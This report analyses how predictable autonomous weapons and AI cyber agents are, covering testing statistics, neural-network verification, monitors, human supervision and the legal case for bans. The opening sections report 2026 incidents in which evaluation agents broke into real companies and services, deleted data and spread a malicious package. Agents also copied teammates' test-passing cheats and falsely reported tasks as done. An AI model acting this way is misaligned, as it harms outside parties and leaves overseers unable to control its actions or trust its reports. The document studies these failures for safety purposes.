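In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many already had a right answer but assumed, in their written reasoning, that the scorer would reject one obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their results. To foresee the attack, an operator would have had to guess both the agents' abilities and their mistake about the scorer.

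Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team received an alert about suspicious activity in its network, and the team connected that activity to the intrusion the next day.

As with the Patriot at Dhahran, people had seen earlier warning signs without working out what they would lead to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report adds that an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy use by the agents brought down the software service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed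 the tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared.

OpenAI named four behaviours of the models that contributed: cheating for a higher score (a form of specification gaming), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and the adoption of goals from other agents. The clearest figures are for persistence. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents that were stuck were much more likely to join the discussion.

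The instructions and software a model ran with also mattered. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the usual ChatGPT setup. A rate measured with or without that setup would be almost useless for predicting behaviour in the other case.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. It disclosed this incident on 9 September. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no others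 as serious.

In all four cases the testers expected a sealed simulation, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Its task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The internet connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

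| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not analysed this in depth by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
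| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the misconfiguration, saying the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew part of this explanation and said the models themselves were at fault for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing the task recklessly.

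The evidence for the first fault is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the history, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be likely signs of real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly described only about 1 per cent that way. When researchers replayed the run to a point shortly after the model settled on publishing the package and questioned it, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of replies that its actions might affect real systems. By about the 250th action, this had dropped to about 15 per cent, although the internet it was using was still real.

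The best evidence of recklessness comes from replays with altered surroundings. At one decision point, Mythos 5 described the target as possibly real in about 11 per cent of replays, rising to 88 per cent when signs of a real system were added. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays both with and without these signs. It abandoned its original route only when the text explicitly placed the host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. The misconfiguration therefore explains how the model reached real systems, but correcting the mistaken description of them would not reliably have stopped it.

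None of this establishes what the model "believed", and Anthropic concedes that in July it relied too heavily on the model's written reasoning.

A single run is weak evidence of how an AI agent usually behaves. In one run, the internal research model stopped its attack, which Anthropic first cited as a tentative sign that newer models behaved better. When researchers replayed the run from various points, the model usually continued attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

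Anthropic also recreated a similar situation to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. These figures are hard to apply to real networks because the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

### Related cases at Meta, Google and a British institute

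On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the company's internal systems. Meta had expected a closed test and blamed the breach on a misconfiguration by Irregular.

In a similar case in May, Google's Gemini models got onto the open internet while Irregular was testing them and broke into three companies' servers (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

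Irregular therefore took part in the tests behind all the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents involved different fictional scenarios, so the two companies may be using "scenario" differently. Either way, the cases resemble a common-mode failure, because models from three competing developers entered strangers' systems after one contractor's tests left a connection open. The cases are therefore not three independent estimates of how often such incidents happen.

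Clearer instructions may not be enough to keep AI agents within scope. Anthropic suggested in July that stating which systems were out of scope would probably have prevented its incidents, but a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, casts doubt on this. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. OpenAI says that the instructions had named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI still identified 19 cases in which agents went too far, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

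### How cheating spreads among agents

At the height of the Hugging Face attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Some agents refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. A different agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

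The incident alone cannot show whether the agents influenced one another or responded alike to the same hard tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated these explanations in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

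In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually marked as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments, all using one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 7% |
| An empty record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
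| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

This model cheated 7 per cent of the time when tested alone, and 13 times as often when a teammate had got away with cheating, although its weights and the rule against cheating were the same. A developer who tested it only alone would therefore have underestimated how often it would cheat in a team. The selling program in the 2010 crash posed the same problem, because its effect depended on what other firms' programs did. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls safety "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

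Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and there is evidence for both. The accepted label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may supply a method that works. Adding a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, although the displayed code was the same. But 68 per cent is still high, and many agents copied cheats they knew a reviewer had rejected, which permission cannot easily explain.

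A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came early. Among agents given the same warning, 20 per cent cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent once the record had marked it as accepted.

Cheating spread in some cases but not others. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but none of 3,055 cheated when the agents moved to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour may not carry over to other tasks or versions, since an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

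About four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on the same model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the 94 per cent figure is not an estimate for cyber operations. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar behaviour in a team of Gemini agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of every submission that passed the checker. The researchers had set out to study collaboration.

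### Agents that misreport their own work

Operators who cannot watch every step may rely on an agent's reports, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution. In February 2026 the team set up six agents with email accounts, long-term memory and command-line access, then had twenty researchers use them for two weeks and try to make them fail. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

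The resulting eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed private information, damaged their own systems, passed unsafe habits to one another and used up computing resources in endless loops. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. A supervisor who read only the agents' reports would have missed some of these failures.

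The study shows that such failures can happen but does not measure how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, and the agents resisted some of the attempts. The agents were less independent than their access allowed. They often got stuck during set-up, their scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and they tended to ask for instructions even after their owners had told them to act on their own.

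### Whether armed forces could rely on cyber agents

Armed forces might want agents that could run a whole cyber operation, from finding a target to disabling it, without a link to headquarters. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent.

Sceptics expect AI agents to be too brittle to work unsupervised. A real operation takes many steps, defenders change their systems while it is under way, and one clumsy command can reveal it. Dubber and Lazar take the danger seriously but call autonomous decision-making "the weakest link", because success in simplified test exercises is little guide to performance on messy real networks.

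The opposing argument is that networks are more orderly than battlefields. Computers communicate in standard formats, and thousands of organisations run the same software. When a command fails, an agent often gets an error message it can use, and it can usually try again within seconds, whereas a drone that crashes into a wall cannot.

Events in 2026 mostly suggest that AI agents can sustain long operations, which sceptics had doubted. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Happe and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and that in July a language model carried out every part of a real ransomware operation. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes another case, in which attackers used a group of agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under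 six hours, and the agents solved technical problems without an operator.

These successes may make the agents look more capable than they are, because failed attacks rarely become public and criminals can move on to an easier victim. The first three Claude incidents also involved basic weaknesses. A military unit usually needs to reach one particular, well-defended system by a certain time, and none of these cases shows that an agent can do that reliably.

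The argument from order also has a gap, because standard formats help an agent operate a computer but do not identify the computer's owner or the people who depend on it. Opus 4.7 operated a company's systems competently, but it was the wrong company. Mythos 5 could not choose which 15 systems would install its package. For a commander, an agent that easily breaks into the wrong target is worse than one that fails to break in.

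Military developers would also find some civilian safeguards hard to use. A company can train or filter a model to refuse cyberattacks in general, but a military agent would have to carry out authorised attacks and refuse all others. The AISI test suggests that listing the permitted targets does not ensure this. An agent that could copy itself, as a worm does, would be even harder to call back after a mistake.

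Dubber and Lazar expect rivalry between states to push governments to field AI cyber agents before fully testing them. Secrecy would add to the risk. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had published its own, but armed forces are unlikely to warn one another like this.

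## What testing, proof and limits on use can establish

Developers and commanders can try to make an autonomous system more predictable by testing it, proving mathematically that it has a certain property, restricting where and for how long it acts, or having a person supervise it. Each method depends on assumptions that may not hold in war or on an open network.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a weapon has an unknown chance *p* of attacking a wrong target on any mission. If missions are independent, the chance that *n* in a row go well is

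(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

Testers often want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit. This means that a weapon whose true rate was at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the number of failure-free trials they need is

*n* ≈ 3/*p*.

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

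Stricter limits on failure rates soon become impossible to test. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, testing software to that standard would take 3 billion hours, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running day and night. In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid this much testing. One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write two versions of a program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming that the failures are independent takes about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

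Kalra and Paddock made a similar argument about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop would need more than 12 years, though Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. Waymo has since driven about that far by carrying passengers on public roads, but armed forces have no peacetime equivalent.

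Testing works better for modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found scientific support only for fairly modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can measure reliability usefully in some cases, though probably not in all. Supporting a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100 takes only 300 trials without a failure. That rate might be acceptable for a single-use munition over open sea, but not for a weapon that carries many missiles over a town.

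### When a clean record misleads

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future missions. Suppose a weapon passes 30,000 trials in clear weather but fails on half of its missions in fog. If one mission in a hundred is foggy, its real failure rate is 1 in 200, fifty times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that it appeared to meet.

According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, developers trained the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, Project Maven, largely on data from the war in Afghanistan. When the US military tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine, it was of little help until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

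An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for conditions in which the weapon fails. People had played against KataGo for years without finding the ring attack, but an attacker trained to beat it then won almost every game.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. A developer who retrains a weapon's network every month would strictly need 1,000 new trials a day to keep supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but they show how the weapon behaves only in the simulator.

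Military testing has not fully adapted to AI systems. American programmes commonly rate a technology on a nine-step scale, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that an AI system could reach step seven, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on anything unlike its training data. They recommend also assessing the quality of the data, the training of the operators and the evidence for trusting the system. This could require thousands of simulated sorties and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The Pentagon is building shared facilities for such tests.

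This would be an improvement, but 3,000 sorties without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. An army that launched 10,000 such drones could still see about ten fail, even if the simulation were perfect.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). For an image classifier, the region usually contains one photograph and every version of it with no pixel changed by more than a small amount *ε*. The property is that the classifier labels all of them correctly.

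The two-input radar network from the earlier sections is small enough to verify by hand:

*h*₁ = max(0, 1.5*x*₁ − 1.0*x*₂ + 0.2)

*h*₂ = max(0, −0.5*x*₁ + 2.0*x*₂ + 0.1)

*y* = 0.6*h*₁ + 0.4*h*₂ − 0.3

For a radar with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.4, the output is 0.5. Suppose the weapon classifies a radar as hostile when the output is above 0.4, and engineers want to prove that shifting either input by up to 0.05 cannot change this classification.

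The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. Here *h*₁ is at least 0.875 and *h*₂ at least 0.375, so the output is at least

0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.375 − 0.3 = 0.375.

That is below 0.4, so the proof fails, even though the true minimum is 0.455. The calculated bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of *h*₁, which occurs when *x*₂ is high, with the lowest value of *h*₂, which occurs when *x*₂ is low, and both cannot happen at once. If the engineers divide the region into quarters and repeat the calculation for each, the lowest bound rises to 0.415, which proves the property.

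Modern verification programs track such dependencies between units and split the region only where necessary. In the worst case, the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. In 2026, the best one settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network in the competition had 138 million learned numbers, but most had fewer than ten million.

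The people who set the problems often simplified the networks first, for example by replacing most of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. These results therefore do not mean that engineers could verify 94 per cent of the networks in real weapons.

Training a network to be easy to verify also makes it less accurate. The table shows results for three such networks on two standard collections of small photographs.

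| Photographs | Largest change allowed to each pixel | Labelled correctly | Proved correct for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% of its range | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.4% | 41% | 28% |

The best defended CIFAR-10 networks still classify about 74 per cent of pictures correctly under attack. That is twice the percentage for which correct classification has been proved against changes of about the same size, but it shows only that the attackers' methods failed on those pictures.

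A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 competing tools, including one answer from the winner. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice.

### Why "no civilian is attacked" is hard to prove

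To prove that a weapon never attacks a civilian, engineers would need to define which images show a civilian. Nobody can write that definition in terms of pixels. If someone could, the weapon could use it instead of a neural network.

Some systems avoid this difficulty because their inputs are physical measurements. One set of networks in the competition advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, using five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can state a rule for a given range of distances and speeds, and a verifier can check whether the networks follow it for every combination in that range.

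Other researchers use a second network, called a generator, to define the set of images. In one of the competition's problems, the generator draws pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers control the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance closely enough in every picture the generator draws while the distance and the other four numbers stay within small ranges. Engineers could try the same with pictures of civilians, but the proof would not cover anyone the generator had not learned to draw.

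Even a perfect definition of what civilians look like would not be enough to keep a weapon from harming them. Whether someone is a civilian can depend on what they are doing and which organisation they belong to, and a civilian may walk up to a military target after the weapon has selected it.

Language models are even harder to verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, a 2026 study, reports that verifiers can handle only far smaller networks. The number of possible inputs is also a problem, since a model that distinguishes 50,000 pieces of text can receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs just 20 pieces long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that verification is practical only when a formal rule describes the set of inputs, which is rarely true of the documents and error messages an AI agent reads. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*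 (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of harmful output.

Engineers can more easily prove things about the simple code around a network than about the network itself. They might show, for example, that a weapon never sends a fire command while its navigation system reports a position outside a permitted area. Such a proof doesn't cover whom the weapon attacks inside the area, and it rules out firing from outside the area only if the reported position is right.

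### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

A commander who cannot foresee a weapon's individual actions may still be able to foresee the worst it could do. Restricting where the weapon operates limits which people and objects it can reach, restricting how long it operates limits how much the situation can change after launch, and restricting its ammunition limits the number of attacks. Restricting it to a narrow type of target, such as fast objects flying towards a ship, reduces the number of things it could mistake for a target.

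The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, has tight limits of this kind. A loitering weapon such as the Harpy covers far more ground. Suppose that one object in every 1,000 square kilometres, on average, would fool either weapon's software. If such objects are scattered at random, the chance of encountering at least one in an area *A* is

1 − e^(−*A*/1000).

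The table assumes that the gun has a range of two kilometres and that its ship is stationary. It also assumes that the loitering weapon flies at 150 kilometres per hour, that its sensors cover five kilometres to each side, and that it never searches the same ground twice.

| Weapon | Area covered | Chance of encountering a misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | 13 km² | 1% |
| Loitering weapon, 10 minutes | 250 km² | 22% |
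| Loitering weapon, 2.5 hours | 3,750 km² | 98% |

The same software is therefore much more predictable in the gun than in the Harpy, and shortening the Harpy's search makes it more predictable without any change to the code. The gun's crew are also on board and can switch it off. But the gun can fire many times, while the Harpy can attack only once.

Limits must also cover what happens after the weapon fires. In February 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship USS *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the battleship.

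An empty magazine or fuel tank stops a weapon whatever its software does, but a geographic limit stored in its computer fails if an enemy feeds the weapon a false position. Even a reliable limit only makes the worst case foreseeable, and that case can still be terrible, as it was for the drone that carried a single warhead to a known place, the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the Navy, recommended using autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water and in air defence, and moving to harder settings only after learning from the easier ones. This is sensible, although the Patriot's record in 2003 shows that air defence is not always an easy setting.

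### What can replace area limits in a network

Geographical limits do little to contain a cyber system, because it can reach a computer on another continent almost as quickly as one in the next room. The closest substitute is to keep the system on computers with no cable or radio link to the outside. This works for tests, but the system has to leave that isolation to attack a real network.

Operators can also give an agent a list of permitted addresses. The incidents of 2026 suggest enforcing the list with separate equipment that blocks all other traffic, because agents sometimes ignored written instructions. Even then, an agent may escape through a software service it is allowed to use, as OpenAI's agents did, and a permitted computer may turn out to serve a hospital as well as a ministry.

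Limits on time and number need similar care. Developers can simply keep a program from spreading out of control by leaving out the ability to copy itself. If it must spread, they can make every copy stop unless it receives a new permission each hour. If new copies inherit the expiry time of the old ones, a worm that doubles every hour can double at most once more after the developers stop sending permissions. But each copy then needs a working connection to the developers, and autonomous systems are often built to work without one.

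### Monitors and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can pair a complicated controller with a simpler one that takes over when something looks unsafe. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, trace this idea to a design called Simplex. A drone, for example, might let a neural network steer while a short program checks whether it can still stop before a boundary. At 40 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, it needs

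40²/(2 × 4) = 200 metres.

If the program takes half a second to react, the drone covers another 20 metres, so the simple controller must take over at least 220 metres before the boundary. The drone will then stay inside the area even if nobody can predict how the network steers, provided the brakes and position sensor work.

This design works only if a simple program can measure the danger and the system has a safe action to fall back on. No simple program can determine whether a person is a civilian, and for a gun defending a ship, holding fire may be as dangerous as firing. Belter and Głąbowski, who study telecommunications networks, also warn that changing conditions can invalidate earlier safety checks, and that decisions that are acceptable separately may conflict when several controllers act at once.

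Constant checking can also disrupt a system's work and slow it down. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a way to check less often. Engineers leave the large model out of the proof and prove only that a small network is safe for most inputs. They then switch on the monitor only for the remaining inputs.

Another kind of monitor is designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can stop or request help. In 2017 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested a detector called ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. When both methods were set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, a simple check of the network's confidence also accepted 34.7 per cent of images from a different collection, while ODIN accepted 4.3 per cent.

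That is a large improvement, but the detector still rejected 5 per cent of the images it should have accepted. The researchers had adjusted it using examples of unfamiliar images, but a weapon's developers have no examples of disguises the enemy has yet to invent. Detection is also harder when a new object closely resembles a familiar one, as an ambulance may resemble an army lorry.

### When a supervisor can catch a failure

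A supervisor can prevent a wrong attack only by noticing the mistake before the weapon fires, and noticing it later can at best prevent the next wrong attack.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. In 2026 it proposed an American law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. One of the two studies it cites for these times tested drivers in a laboratory, so the figures may not apply to combat. ARI also argues that operators need more than ten seconds to properly assess and override a recommendation, so five seconds looks too short.

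The time a supervisor has for each decision also depends on how many decisions there are. If software proposes a target every five seconds and a supervisor needs seven to assess each one, about 35 targets will be waiting after ten minutes. The supervisor then has to slow the system down or approve targets without assessing them properly.

Supervision can fail even when there is enough time, if supervisors trust the machine too much. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it "automation bias", and research cited by ARI finds that time pressure makes it worse. Suppose 1 per cent of proposed targets are wrong. A supervisor who rejects nine in ten of those reduces the error rate to 0.1 per cent, but one who rejects only one in twenty reduces it to 0.95 per cent. Supervisors are more useful if they can see the original image or data from another sensor,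 rather than only the machine's label.

People may also struggle when they suddenly have to take over from a machine. When ice disabled the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to take control. They recognised the lost readings within 11 seconds, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes this partly to automation that the pilots found hard to understand.

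Even a supervisor who can stop a system immediately has to notice the problem first. In July 2026, OpenAI's security team received its alert three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

Human judgement does not guarantee safety either. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA's figure measures misidentification's share of civilian casualties, not how often soldiers misidentified people, so it cannot establish whether a machine would do better.

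CNA draws a practical lesson from the war in Afghanistan, where from 2009 international forces put more of their effort to protect civilians into planning, for example by observing normal daily life in an area before an operation. Civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. Commanders could prepare in the same way before launching an autonomous weapon, but their observations would soon go out of date, for example if a new market opened after they had studied the area's traffic.

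## The argument that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, has called on states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. The ICRC and the United Nations repeated the call in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that by "unpredictable" they meant weapons whose operators cannot tell what effects a use of force will have, whether because of the weapon's design or what happens after launch.

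The reasoning behind the call runs roughly as follows:

1. To use force lawfully and responsibly, a person must be able to foresee a weapon's effects well enough.
2. In realistic conditions, nobody can foresee the effects of some autonomous weapons that well.
3. Limits on use and human supervision cannot close the gap.
4. So nobody should use those weapons.

The argument covers only some autonomous weapons, and much of the dispute is about how many there are and who decides.

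### How much foresight the law requires

Commanders have always acted under uncertainty. An artillery officer does not know exactly where a shell will land, or whether a family moved into the target building overnight. The law of war allows for this, so an unforeseen death does not by itself make an attack unlawful. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this rule to Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

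But the artillery officer can usually estimate the odds. Suppose an attack will kill three civilians if the weapon picks the wrong target. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, which the officer can weigh against the value of the target. If the officer knows only that the chance is between 1 and 50 per cent, the expected number is between 0.03 and 1.5, a fiftyfold range.

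The officer could still assume the worst figure and attack only if the target justified that much harm, as a launcher about to fire on a city might. The first premise is therefore sound if it requires only that users have some basis for an upper limit on the harm, not that they foresee every effect. If nobody has tested a weapon in the conditions in which it will be used, that limit has to come from something other than its software, such as a small warhead or an empty stretch of sea.

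The ICRC has stated the standard in different ways. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* objects that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. Soldiers firing artillery barrages often don't know this either, so it cannot be the whole test. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a more careful rule that forbids using an autonomous weapon when its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires.

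### Comparing machines with soldiers and dogs

Soldiers are unpredictable too. They get tired, frightened and angry, and they misidentify people, as when American troops mistook girls with sickles for armed men. Machines do not panic or take revenge, and they may make fewer mistakes. There is no good public comparison of the two in the same combat conditions. But suppose soldiers attack the wrong target once in 100 attacks and a machine once in 200.

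A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer wrong attacks. An army that makes 1,000 attacks with soldiers can expect 10 wrong ones. If cheap drones with half that error rate lead it to make 10,000 attacks, it can expect 50. This is a reason to limit the number of attacks, but it has little to do with unpredictability, because a commander could calculate the expected number beforehand.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem, since drones with the same software may all fail together. Lawyers normally judge each attack separately when deciding whether harm to civilians is excessive. A lawyer reviewing drone attacks this way would see the same 1 in 200 chance of error whether the mistakes were scattered over a year or all came on one foggy day, and would have to assess the whole fleet to see the difference.

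Shared software also makes mistakes faster to correct. No army can retrain all its soldiers overnight, but engineers can fix a fault in every drone that quickly once they discover it.

Machines also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. An officer knows roughly when soldiers become dangerous, such as after two nights without sleep or just after a friend has died, and can rest or replace them. Nothing in an officer's experience explains why a neural network would classify a meaningless pattern as a vehicle with high confidence. Testing can make some of these errors familiar. The second premise therefore holds for weapons when nobody has worked out the conditions under which they fail, even if they make no more mistakes than soldiers do.

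Wood compares the users of opaque weapons to dog handlers and thinks soldiers can manage such uncertainty, as they have long done with animals that sometimes disobey. Other writers have compared opaque weapons to child soldiers, but Wood thinks this makes the weapons seem more unpredictable than they need to be. Training matters as much as ability. When told to fetch, a Labrador trained for hunting will bolt over any obstacle, while one trained to guide a blind person will first make sure that the person is safe. A handler has to know which dog they have and whether it suits the mission.

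The comparison works best for a dog that stays near its handler. In 1941 the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. Some reportedly panicked at the gunfire and ran back to the Soviet trenches, where the explosives went off. Once released, these dogs were much like autonomous weapons that could not be recalled, and their handlers' familiarity with them helped little.

Wood also assumes that the weapons in question are predictable enough for soldiers to control their effects, and accepts that using a "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable" system would be impermissible. That is close to the ICRC's conclusion. They disagree mainly about how many real weapons are that unpredictable, and only evidence about particular weapons can settle this.

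### Uses that are already well bounded

The third premise is false for some weapons, such as the Phalanx guns that defend ships. American rules treat this kind of use as less risky and waive a special senior review for supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle.

The ICRC also accepts some narrow uses. It wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use, and may lose that status before the weapon arrives. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. A tank's status does not change in this way, so the operator has one less thing to predict.

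These restrictions do not solve the whole problem. A tank is always a military object, but the street around it may be full of people, and a network may misclassify a tractor as a tank. Narrow limits also rule out many of the missions where armed forces most want autonomy, such as long searches where jamming prevents supervision. The third premise is most plausible for those missions.

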